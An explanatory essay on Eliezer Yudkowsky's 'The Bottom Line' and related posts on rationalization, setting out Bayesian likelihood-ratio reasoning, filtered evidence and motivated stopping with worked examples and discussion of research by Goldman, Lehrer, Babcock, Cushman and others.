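# Yudkowsky's "The Bottom Line" and the Sequences on rationalization

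## The argument of "The Bottom Line"

"The Bottom Line" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 28 September 2007. It argues that if people pick a conclusion before weighing the evidence, the arguments they add afterward do not make it more reliable. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had already discussed errors of judgment in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), written for a book on global catastrophes.

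The welcome page of the group blog Overcoming Bias, quoted in *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008), included the question "How can we obtain beliefs closer to reality?" Yudkowsky's posts there became known as the Sequences, and are now hosted on LessWrong, the community site he started in 2009. In the later arrangement by theme, "The Bottom Line" is the fourth of fourteen posts in the group *Against Rationalization*. The group's introduction describes much of human reasoning as story-telling that makes present beliefs feel more coherent without necessarily making them more accurate. Three posts on the same theme followed within about a month: *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* on 29 September, "Rationalization" on 30 September, and *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007) at the end of October.

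### Evidence and likelihood ratios

The post contains no equations, but behind it stands a standard result in probability, Bayes' theorem, and the argument is easier to check with the theorem in view. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing some piece of evidence. A posterior is the probability they should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio takes them from one to the other: it is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In terms of odds (a probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, and 75% is 3:1) the rule is

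posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio above 1 favors the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. An observation with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not evidence.

Yudkowsky prefers a causal picture of the same thing. In *What is Evidence?*, which he posted six days before "The Bottom Line", he defines evidence as an event "entangled" with whatever one wants to know about. He means that the two vary together because of cause and effect, and he warns readers not to take the word in its physics sense. Light bounces off an untied shoelace, reaches the eye, and causes the belief that the lace is untied. Had the lace been tied, different light would have reached the eye and caused a different belief. The link can also run through a common cause, as when low air pressure both moves a barometer and brings a storm.

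Yudkowsky's example of a useless signal is a machine that beeps whether its user enters winning or losing lottery numbers. A commenter on the post supplied a subtler case. A player deals two cards face down from a shuffled deck and asks whether their colors match. The color of the right-hand card helps determine the answer, but seeing that it is red leaves the probability of a match at 25 in 51. A causal connection alone is therefore not enough to make something evidence, and the likelihood ratio is the safer test. Yudkowsky also points out that a belief is an event with causes, so it can be evidence about its own subject. "The Bottom Line" applies the same idea to a sentence on a sheet of paper.

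### The two boxes

Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one of them holds a diamond. Various signs suggest which one, but none is known to be perfectly reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp, and perhaps no box with a diamond is ever shiny. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and B's owner outbids A's. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper, "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" He then fills in the lines above: B has a blue stamp, A is shiny, B is lighter than A. He leaves out every sign that favors A.

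Another person at the auction, the curious inquirer, wants to know which box holds the diamond. She first writes down all the signs that distinguish the boxes, then works out a probability from them, and finally writes at the bottom that she gives box B an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

Yudkowsky asks what each of these bottom lines is evidence of, taken simply as ink. It helps, he suggests, to be illiterate here, because the meaning of the words gets in the way, much as people who see the word "green" printed in red often answer "green" when asked for the color. He then pictures a large collection of worlds in which the same auction takes place. Among the worlds with this particular ink at the bottom of the page, in what share does box B hold the diamond? (His worlds are "Everett branches", the parallel histories of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, or "Tegmark duplicates",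 copies of our situation elsewhere in a vast reality. Nothing hangs on either. A long series of similar auctions does just as well.)

The post gives no figures for the stamps, so these are invented. Suppose each box has a 50% prior chance of holding the diamond, and 60% of diamond boxes and 20% of empty boxes have a blue stamp. Suppose also that, given what the boxes contain, they are stamped independently. The inquirer sees a stamp on B and none on A. The probability of that pattern is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if the diamond is in B, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if it is in A. The likelihood ratio is 6:1 and the prior odds were 1:1, so she writes 6/7, or about 86%. The stamp on B alone would give 3:1, or 75%, and the missing stamp on A raises this to 86%.

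If the stamps had been different, she would have written something else. If each box holds the diamond in half of 1,000 auctions, the expected counts are as follows.

| Stamps she sees | Diamond in B | Diamond in A | What she writes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 240 | 40 | 86% |
| A only | 40 | 240 | 14% |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Neither | 160 | 160 | 50% |

What she writes varies with the location of the diamond. In 440 of the auctions she learns nothing from the stamps, so she accurately writes 50%.

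The clever arguer's conclusion depends on who paid him. If the bids have nothing to do with the contents of the boxes, he is as likely to write "B" when B is empty as when B holds the diamond. The likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who knows only his conclusion should stay at 50%. But the bids might carry some information. If the diamond's owner wins the bidding 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the posterior probability that B holds the diamond is 60%. Yudkowsky also mentions the opposite possibility, that owners who fear their box is empty bid higher. If the diamond's owner wins only 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 2/3, and the arguer's "B" is evidence against B.

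All of these figures come from the bidding. The arguer can put two reasons above his conclusion or twenty, and among all the worlds where he wrote "B" at the bottom, the share with the diamond in B stays the same. (What a listener should make of the blue stamp itself, once the arguer has mentioned it, is the subject of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*.)

### What the argument assumes

The story relies on the likelihood-ratio definition of evidence, under which a sign is evidence for a claim only if the sign is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Anyone who accepts probabilities at all is unlikely to reject this definition.

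Yudkowsky also claims that the process by which someone chose a conclusion determines how well the conclusion tracks the truth. This nearly follows from the definition, because the words "box B" can appear more often in worlds where B has the diamond only if something connected with the diamond influenced the choice of words. The claim concerns how often conclusions produced by a given process turn out right. It is different from the observation that "B contains the diamond" is already true or false once written, which holds for any sentence about the boxes, however it was chosen.

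A conclusion can be strong evidence even though its evidential value is fixed before the arguments for it are written. If the arguer had secretly X-rayed both boxes and agreed to work only for the owner of the diamond, his bottom line would be excellent evidence of where the diamond was, however bad the reasons above it.

The remaining premise is that arguments added later change neither the ink nor the boxes. It holds in the parable because Yudkowsky gives the arguer a pen whose ink cannot be erased. Outside the parable, it has to be checked for each person. *Against the Bottom Line* objects that people always argue from a conclusion, and a commenter replied that a conclusion somebody might still drop is not yet a bottom line. Of the three premises, this is the most likely to fail in real life. Where it fails, the later arguments count because they are part of the process that chooses the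 conclusion.

### The squealing brakes

Yudkowsky means the parable mainly as a caution about one's own thinking. His example is a driver whose car makes a metallic squeal when braking. The driver does not want to face the cost of new brakes, so looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing, and may find quite good ones. But Yudkowsky says the driver actually decided by the rule "Never repair anything expensive", and the share of such drivers who survive, across all the worlds, depends on how good that rule is.

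A driver who follows this rule concludes that the car is fine whether the brakes are sound or worn through, so the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the beep of the lottery machine. If badly worn brakes cost more to fix, and the driver is quickest to find excuses when the bill is highest, then "my car is fine" even becomes a mild sign that it is not.

Yudkowsky sums up his argument by saying that one's "effectiveness as a rationalist is determined by whichever algorithm actually writes the bottom line". An algorithm here is the procedure, conscious or not, that settles what a person will believe or do. Reliabilism is a closely related idea in philosophy. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the processes that cause it, meaning their tendency to produce true beliefs. Wishful thinking and guesswork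 fail this test, while good reasoning and ordinary eyesight pass.

Goldman saw a difficulty in his own view that also applies to the brakes example. The reliability of a process depends on how broadly or narrowly one describes it. A process described narrowly enough happens only once, so it is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The driver's conduct fits "Never repair anything expensive", "Never repair the brakes" and "Put off every repair until payday", but people who live by these rules will not crash equally often. Yudkowsky gives no method for deciding which rule the driver is really following. This hardly matters for the brakes, since none of the rules depends on their state. It would matter more for a person who partly wants to save money and partly wants to know whether the brakes need repair.

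Goldman and Yudkowsky treat luck differently. Goldman imagines a benevolent demon who arranges things so that beliefs formed by wishful thinking usually come true, and he admits that he is unsure whether such beliefs would then be justified. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty because he is asking about success. He accepts "Never repair anything expensive" if it is a good algorithm.

### Lehrer's lawyer

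In the parable and the car example, the arguments that come after the conclusion are also one-sided. A harder test is a case where someone writes the conclusion first, for a terrible reason, and then finds a sound argument for it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised such a case in 1971, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses it at length. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it.

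Someone has committed eight grisly murders. All the evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of them, and everybody believes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer, however, has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because he reads it in the cards. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a very complicated line of reasoning which shows that the client is innocent of that murder, and recognizes that the reasoning works. But the crimes are so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. The proof alone could not have overcome that wish, and only his trust in the cards keeps him believing in his client's innocence. Lehrer concluded that the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

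Suppose the lawyer consults the cards about 100 clients, 50 of them innocent, and the cards come up "innocent" for half of the innocent and half of the guilty. He believes 50 clients are innocent and is right about 25. If he then searches for proofs, he is still right about only 25, because he goes on believing all 50 are innocent whether or not he finds proofs. This matches the argument of "The Bottom Line", with tarot cards instead of bids determining the conclusion. But suppose he finds valid proofs from true premises for ten of the 50. All ten of those clients are innocent, and someone who had never heard of the cards could learn this by reading the proofs.

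Whether a reliable method produced a belief is a separate question from whether the believer now has good reasons for it. The lawyer's method does no better than a coin, but in ten cases he has excellent reasons for what he believes. Yudkowsky's argument addresses only the method's reliability, so a reader who takes "the arguments change nothing" to mean "the arguments prove nothing" concludes more than the argument supports.

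Goldman draws much the same distinction using the terms "ex post" and "ex ante". A belief is justified ex post if the person holds it and it came about in the right way. A claim is justified ex ante for a person if it would be suitable for them to believe, given everything else in their head, whether or not they believe it and whatever their actual motive. Goldman explains ex ante justification in terms of what the person would come to believe by applying a reliable method. The lawyer fits this awkwardly, because his feelings would have stopped the proof from convincing him. As for ex post justification, to the extent that Goldman clearly imagines the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, he finds it wrong to say that the lawyer knows, or even has a justified belief.

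Bondy and Carter disagree in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. They hold that the lawyer really does infer his client's innocence from the evidence, and that drawing an inference is enough to base a belief on it. On their account, the important thing is that he takes his belief in the evidence to be a good reason for his belief in the conclusion. They also offer a cleaner version of the case, in which brain scientists have tampered with a lawyer so that the evidence, which she fully understands, can't produce or sustain her belief. They say her belief still seems justified. In reply to the objection that the original lawyer's reasoning is too fragile to count as skillful, they argue that a basketball player who sinks a free throw shoots skillfully even if the gym lights could have failed but didn't.

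The comparison supports the skill of the lawyer's inference more than it supports his belief, because his proof does not cause the belief in the way that the player's throw puts the ball through the hoop. There is also a problem with letting people base a belief on whatever they sincerely take to be a good reason for it. Once the driver with the squealing brakes has convinced himself that his excuses are good reasons, he would be basing his belief on them too, and we could criticize only the quality of the excuses. Bondy and Carter do not defend the method. They grant that the lawyer could easily have drawn a different card, that his belief is therefore unsafe, and that he may not have knowledge.

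Yudkowsky drew the distinction himself the following year in *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post about attacking beliefs for their origins. He separates what first caused someone to hold a belief from the belief's "current justificational status", meaning everything now known that counts for or against it. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that no longer matters because experiments have since established the structure. Yet Yudkowsky opens the same post by asking what could determine the reliability of a belief, if not its causes.

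The two remarks are compatible if one asks what sustains a belief now as well as what started it. Goldman counts both among the belief's causes. Kekulé's dream supplied the idea, but chemists now believe in the ring because of the experiments, and would have given it up if the experiments had gone against it. The lawyer's proof is as good as the chemists' evidence, but his belief in his client's innocence does not depend on it, and he would have kept that belief if the proof had failed.

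The driver could end up in the lawyer's position. Suppose he is looking for reasons not to pay, and he has a mechanic measure the brake pads, which turn out to be thick. He now has an excellent reason to think his brakes are sound. But if the pads had been thin, he would have found another reason not to pay and driven home.

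## Reasoning backward, and deciding when to stop looking

Two days after "The Bottom Line", Yudkowsky argued in *Rationalization* (2007) that "rationalization", the usual word for what the driver with the squealing brakes is doing, is misleading. Nobody can make rational what was not rational already, so he compares the word to calling lying "truthization". He defines rationalization as starting from a conclusion and looking for arguments to list above it, as the clever arguer does, whereas the curious inquirer starts from the signs and looks for a probability.

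Yudkowsky calls the first process a forward flow and the second a backward flow. A rationalizer may think hard and learn a good deal, but only about which arguments favor his side. Yudkowsky writes that arguing for a fixed proposition can persuade more people to believe it but cannot make it more true. A belief can become more accurate only by changing, and the rationalizer is trying to keep his belief unchanged.

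### Why an honest search has no known result

Behind this distinction is a rule that Yudkowsky had set out that August in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that may or may not turn up. If H is true, it is true either along with E or without it, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E). Writing each term with a conditional probability, where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E, turns this into

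P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not E)P(H|not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is. So a person's expected posterior before looking must equal their prior. The inquirer at the auction, for example, had a 28% chance of ending at 86%, a 28% chance of ending at 14% and a 44% chance of staying at 50%. The average is 50%, the same as her prior.

Yudkowsky's example of people who broke the rule comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, since witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt too. But P(H|E) and P(H|not E) cannot both be higher than P(H), because P(H) is their weighted average, so accusers who count a good life as a sign of witchcraft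 have to count a bad life as a sign of innocence. Spee heard both halves of the accusers' reasoning because he had seen many trials, while anyone who followed a single trial heard only one.

Yudkowsky concludes that one can seek evidence to test a theory, but never to confirm it. One can still have good reason to think that a test will probably support the theory. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure of a hypothesis, and a test has a 98% chance of coming out positive if she is right and a 50% chance if she is wrong. She has about a 93% chance of seeing a positive result, which would raise her confidence to about 95%. In the other 7% of cases, her confidence would drop to about 26%. Weighted by these chances, her average confidence after the test is still 90%. The rule excludes any search that she expects to raise her confidence on average, including one that can only raise it. If she knows this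 morning that she will be 95% sure by evening whatever she finds, either she already has grounds for being 95% sure or the day's findings should not change her confidence.

In the post on rationalization, Yudkowsky uses this to criticize a respected habit in science. Traditional Rationalists, his name for people who hold the older ideals of scientific reasoning, see nothing wrong with a scientist who grows fond of a hypothesis and looks for an experiment that proves it. They say the scientist's pride drives science forward. Yudkowsky agrees, and also accepts that it is easier to find a prosecutor and a defender with opposite biases than one unbiased person. He would still prefer the scientist to test the hypothesis out of curiosity, with experiments that could shift her beliefs in a direction she doesn't know beforehand.

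This complaint is weaker than the one against the clever arguer, because an experiment can fail. If the result has those 98% and 50% chances whatever the scientist hopes, her hopes do not change its strength as evidence. They do harm if they lead her to choose an experiment that would succeed even if her hypothesis were false, or to explain away a failure.

### Starting from a hunch

In 2012 a LessWrong user called gRR objected, in *Against the Bottom Line*, that people cannot reason in the way Yudkowsky seemed to demand. gRR reaches conclusions by intuition, through a process mostly closed to introspection, then looks for a chain of reasoning to support them, and afterward checks the chain and changes or discards whatever is faulty. Without a conclusion in view, gRR wrote, an argument has no direction. On this account, biases cause errors during the checking, when gRR may stop too early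 or may replace a faulty argument for the favored side but not for the alternatives.

A commenter answered that a conclusion still open to checking is not yet a bottom line, because the algorithm "hadn't actually terminated". One can still ask how good the algorithm is, but that now includes how it explores, whether it might reject the conclusion and when it stops. gRR accepted this but maintained that, in practice, people can do little about how their intuitions arise, so their real defense must be to check them.

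Another participant in the thread described a decision that fits the reply well. Unable to choose between two options, this person picked one almost at random and spent hours imagining how to defend it to family, friends and coworkers. It proved too hard to defend. The other option was easier, some of the arguments for it were compelling, and the person switched. The first choice resembled a bottom line, except that the person could still change it. The commenter admitted that the method was flawed because the imagined audience favored the less shameful choice.

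The reply rescues Yudkowsky's argument but makes it harder to apply, since you can't tell from a finished piece of reasoning whether its author would have dropped the conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) offer some help in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. They think it is often fine to settle on a conclusion and then look for its grounds. By their definition, people rationalize when something other than a good reason makes them favor a conclusion and then biases their search for grounds. In one of their examples, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that he should be more careful, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that everyone keeps extra change. If she had watched someone else pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

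Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether the person would have stayed about as confident if those justifications had not been available, and whether the person would have found them good enough without the preference. For Dana, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. They treat such answers as symptoms of rationalization rather than its definition, partly because even strongly motivated people sometimes give up when they can find nothing plausible to say.

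The psychologist Ziva Kunda had made that limit part of her theory in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990). She proposed that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications. If so, most real rationalizers fall somewhere between the inquirer and the arguer. Suppose someone eventually abandons 30% of their false cherished beliefs and 2% of their true ones. If they still hold a given belief, that is evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, enough to move a listener from 50% to 58%. This is weak evidence, but it is better than the word of an arguer who sold his conclusion at random.

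### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

If the whole procedure for reaching a conclusion matters, so does the decision to stop looking for evidence. Yudkowsky discusses this decision in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (28 October 2007). He notes that psychologists usually give their subjects the evidence, but someone buying a house has to choose which houses to visit and decide when they have seen enough.

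Yudkowsky builds on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's distinction between motivated skeptics, who ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, and motivated credulists, who ask whether the evidence allows them to accept one they like. He extends this from weighing evidence to looking for it. People with a hidden motive for choosing the current best option also have a motive to stop searching, while people with a hidden motive for rejecting it have a motive to keep searching.

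This can distort someone's conclusions even if they read every piece of evidence correctly. Suppose a claim they want to be true has a 50% chance of being true, and each test of it gives the right answer 80% of the time (these numbers are invented). If the first test supports the claim, they accept it and stop. If not, they run two more tests and go with the majority. They will accept the claim 58% of the time, and they will be right in 80% of acceptances and 91% of rejections. Conservation of expected evidence still holds, because an observer who knew the procedure would assign the claim 80% after an acceptance and about 9% after a rejection, and the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs, is 50%. The mistake is to think that both conclusions were tested equally hard.

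A commenter on the post gave a historical example. If someone drops needles at random onto a floor ruled with parallel lines, the share that cross a line depends on π, so counting the crossings gives an estimate of π. A man named Lazzarini did this and got π right to six decimal places. The commenter thought Lazzarini had clearly dropped the needles in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, which is very close to π, and had stopped as soon as that fraction came up.

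Yudkowsky's example of motivated continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop the disease. He smoked and was a paid consultant to tobacco firms, which Yudkowsky suggests may have given him a hidden motive to find the existing evidence insufficient. The "may" is important because a common cause is a legitimate alternative explanation. Fisher's income doesn't affect whether the gene exists, but it is a reason to give less weight to his opinion that the question was still open, since someone in his position might well have said so whether or not it was.

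Yudkowsky says people should suspect motivated stopping when they have reached a comfortable conclusion but could still get more evidence quickly and easily, for example by looking at a website or spending five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option. They should suspect motivated continuation when the evidence is leaning in a direction they dislike and they decide they need more, especially if the new evidence would be hard to get and they know they cannot get it soon.

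Yudkowsky tells people both to gather more evidence and to decide now. He addresses the apparent inconsistency in a footnote, where he distinguishes an hour's discussion, with the mind cleared of conclusions, from waiting ten years for another $20 million study. The advice in both cases depends on how much the extra evidence would cost and how long it would take. He also says that people can always change their minds later, though this is truer of beliefs than of actions. A patient who changes their mind about surgery after having it cannot undo the operation.

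### Negotiators who knew their side

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues came close to testing whether it matters when people write the bottom line. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), they varied when negotiators learned which side they were on. As Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, pairs of subjects read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One subject played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes of disagreement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, with each $10,000 worth one real dollar. If they never agreed, the real judge's award of $30,560 took effect.

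Before bargaining, the subjects wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. They earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000. Some knew their side before they read the testimony. Others learned it just before the negotiation, after they had read the testimony and made their guesses.

Pairs who knew their sides while reading settled less often. Autor notes that when the subjects learned their sides no longer seemed to matter once the experimenters controlled for their beliefs about the case. His explanation is that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Varying the timing improved on the group's earlier experiments. Pairs with more biased views had settled less often in those too, but something else, such as stubbornness, could have caused both the views and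 the failure to settle.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Subjects who knew their role before studying the case again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the old and new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous because only the direction of the effect held up. They also found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference in settlements.

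*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up using the same lawsuit, tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. After reading the case, students in 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own side. Only one of these pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 others (35%). In the other pairs, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more, on average, than defendants did. The gap was $4,676 in the pairs that listed weaknesses.

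The instructions for the exercise also told plaintiffs that awards often fall below their expectations, and told defendants that awards often exceed theirs, which might have shifted the guesses by itself. But Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier work, telling people about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of deadlocks. People who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

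Appeals to objectivity do not seem to work much better. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which subjects investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their roles still biased their judgments. Babcock's subjects played the parties themselves, and Spamann (2024) cautions that playing an advocate may involve different psychological processes. But according to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research shows that lawyers and law students who represent one side also tend to be overconfident and to judge fairness in self-serving ways.

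### Waiting for a better result

Babcock's negotiators all received the same packet of evidence and could not ask for more. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) let people decide when they had seen enough. Decision Science News carries the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of their work. Ditto and Lopez told subjects that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a test strip and watched for it to change color. Some believed that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, but the subjects for whom this was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

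Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern when people judged a student's intelligence from cards they turned over one at a time. According to Gilbert in Decision Science News, subjects who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something nice to say, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

Some of the extra waiting could be reasonable. People who feel well and think the deficiency is rare should find a bad result more surprising than a good one, and it makes sense to double-check a surprising result. Schwitzgebel and Ellis similarly excuse a reader who looks for flaws in a study by ice cream manufacturers showing that ice cream prolongs life. This defense works less well for the cards, since liking a student is hardly a reason to expect the next card to show that the student is intelligent.

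A one-sided search can also change the evidence it turns up. In a 2003 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, which Autor also describes, students played detectives questioning suspects about a staged theft. The experimenters told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Those who expected guilt were more likely to find it, which Bayes' theorem partly justifies, given what they had been told. But the detectives said they had pressed harder when the suspect was actually innocent. Observers who listened to recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence, a difference that could be due to chance.

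### Cushman's defense of rationalization

The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks that backward reasoning is often useful. His paper *Rationalization is rational* (2020) is mainly about actions. A person does something, makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and then adopts them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between Greece and Thailand for a vacation, and the people came to like the supposed choice more.

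Cushman grants that this habit would be harmful if actions came only from good reasoning or plain mistakes. Someone who wants a cookie from the kitchen but walks into the living room by mistake would conclude that the cookies are in the living room. But people also act from instinct, habit and social norms, which contain information they have never put into words. An infant that crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If it then concludes that they are, it has made up a reason it never had. The conclusion is still true, and natural selection shaped the instinct because falls kill.

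In the terms of "The Bottom Line", the infant's recoil is its bottom line, and a good algorithm produced it. Cushman can therefore accept Yudkowsky's argument and still reject his low opinion of rationalization. He also describes a benefit that the parable leaves out. Inventing a reason does not improve the recoil, but it gives the infant a belief it can use later, in situations that don't trigger the instinct.

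Cushman's case is harder to extend to the driver with the squealing brakes. Ignoring the squeal would make sense if the brakes were sound or if the driver wanted above all to save money. A driver who inferred the second from his own behavior would learn something true, but the rationalizer concludes that the brakes are sound. Cushman says that he touches only superficially on rationalizing beliefs, and he claims only that rationalization is useful on average.

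Other researchers replied to Cushman in the same journal. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts the evidence that people rationalize as much as Cushman supposes. Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalization is a product of evolution, but they see no data showing that it improves reasoning or decisions. They think people rationalize to protect their reputations, because others hold them to account.

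The best reply comes from Thomas and Sarnecka, who point out that rationalization sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making beliefs less accurate. This challenges the weak step in Cushman's argument, the inference from useful behavior to true belief. A hiker who jumps back from every curved stick will avoid the occasional snake with very little effort, so the habit is useful. But if she estimates the number of snakes from how often she jumps, her estimate will be far too high.

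## What one-sided arguments are worth to a listener

People often hear one-sided arguments from a salesman or a lawyer who settled on a conclusion before making the case for it. "The Bottom Line" can be read as saying that listeners should ignore such a case altogether, because the arguer's conclusion depends only on who paid him. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* thought this reading was wrong about both the world and Yudkowsky's own views. The commenter still found it a plausible literal reading of "The Bottom Line" and blamed the text for that.

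Yudkowsky turned to the listener's problem the next day, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* The arguer is not allowed to lie, but he can leave out things he knows, and the listener cannot see the boxes. Each fact he reports is real evidence, and Yudkowsky cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the rule that a Bayesian must take all known evidence into account. Yet if the listener just adds up whatever the arguer mentions, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make them believe anything. Yudkowsky answers that the listener also knows that each fact was reported by this arguer, who has a particular way of choosing what to report, and that they should update on that too.

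With the invented figures for the stamps, a listener who takes "box B has a blue stamp" at face value goes from 50% to 75% confidence that B holds the diamond. But the listener should stay at 50% if they know that B's owner is paying the arguer and that the arguer mentions every fact about the stamps that helps B. A missing stamp on A would help B, so if he doesn't mention A, it must have a stamp too, and the two stamps cancel out. If he reports a stamp on B and no stamp on A, the listener should go to 86%. If he says nothing about stamps, only A has one, and the listener should drop to 14%.

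The arguer's bias does this listener no harm, because they know exactly how it works. They reach the same probabilities as the curious inquirer, who looked at the boxes herself. A listener who knows less about the bias does worse. If there is an even chance that the arguer never looked at box A, his silence about it is weaker evidence, and a listener who hears only about B's stamp should assign a probability of 69%.

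### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. He flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says the probability that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, depending on how he chose which flips to report, and leaves the calculation to the reader.

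Suppose he picked those three flips before tossing the coin and would have reported them however they landed. Each head is twice as probable from a coin that favors heads, so three heads give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the answer is 8/9, or 89%.

Suppose he looks at all ten results and, whenever there are at least three heads, names three of them at random. He is as likely to name one set of three as any other, so the listener learns only that there were at least three heads. That happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favors heads and 70.1% of the time with one that favors tails. The ratio is about 1.42, which makes the probability that the coin favors heads 59%.

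If he names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the odds that the coin favors heads are 8/128, or 1/16, which is a probability of 1/17, about 6%. The listener should now be fairly sure that the coin favors tails, even though all three statements were true and each, taken alone, is evidence that it favors heads.

An advocate for heads who had plenty of time would name every head he had, but his listener would not know at first how many there were. If he named them in random order, the listener's probability that the coin favors heads would change as follows.

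| Heads named so far | While he might have more | If he stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 6 | 91% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

Each head the arguer reports raises the listener's probability, and stopping lowers it. He needs six heads to leave the listener more confident than at the start.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant has not picked, choosing at random when there are two, the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, it is certain to be behind door 1, and the contestant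 should stay.

### Setting out to prove a theorem

The strongest objection to ignoring people who argue for a fixed conclusion comes from mathematics. A mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem knows from the start what the last line should be, but as a commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* pointed out, this doesn't make the proof any less correct. Since Bayesian reasoning approaches ordinary logic as probabilities approach 0 and 1, the commenter suspected that weaker arguments might also hold up when their conclusions are chosen in advance.

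Another participant replied by imagining an advocate called Bob, who looks for a proof of a claim X that he wants people to believe. If he finds one, he shows it to the listener, who becomes certain of X. No proof exists if X is false, so a listener who knows that Bob looked and found nothing should believe X less than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener starts at 50% and Bob has a 70% chance of finding a proof if X is true. The listener's belief rises to 100% if Bob shows a proof and falls to 23% if he doesn't. Bob finds a proof 35% of the time, so the listener's average belief afterwards is still 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

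The same participant concluded that any fixed strategy of Bob's tends to move the listener toward the truth, provided the listener understands the strategy correctly. Bob can keep the listener from learning anything by staying silent, but he cannot make them less accurate overall. A listener who wrongly thinks the speaker chose in advance which coin flips to report will be 89% sure of a claim when they should be 59% sure.

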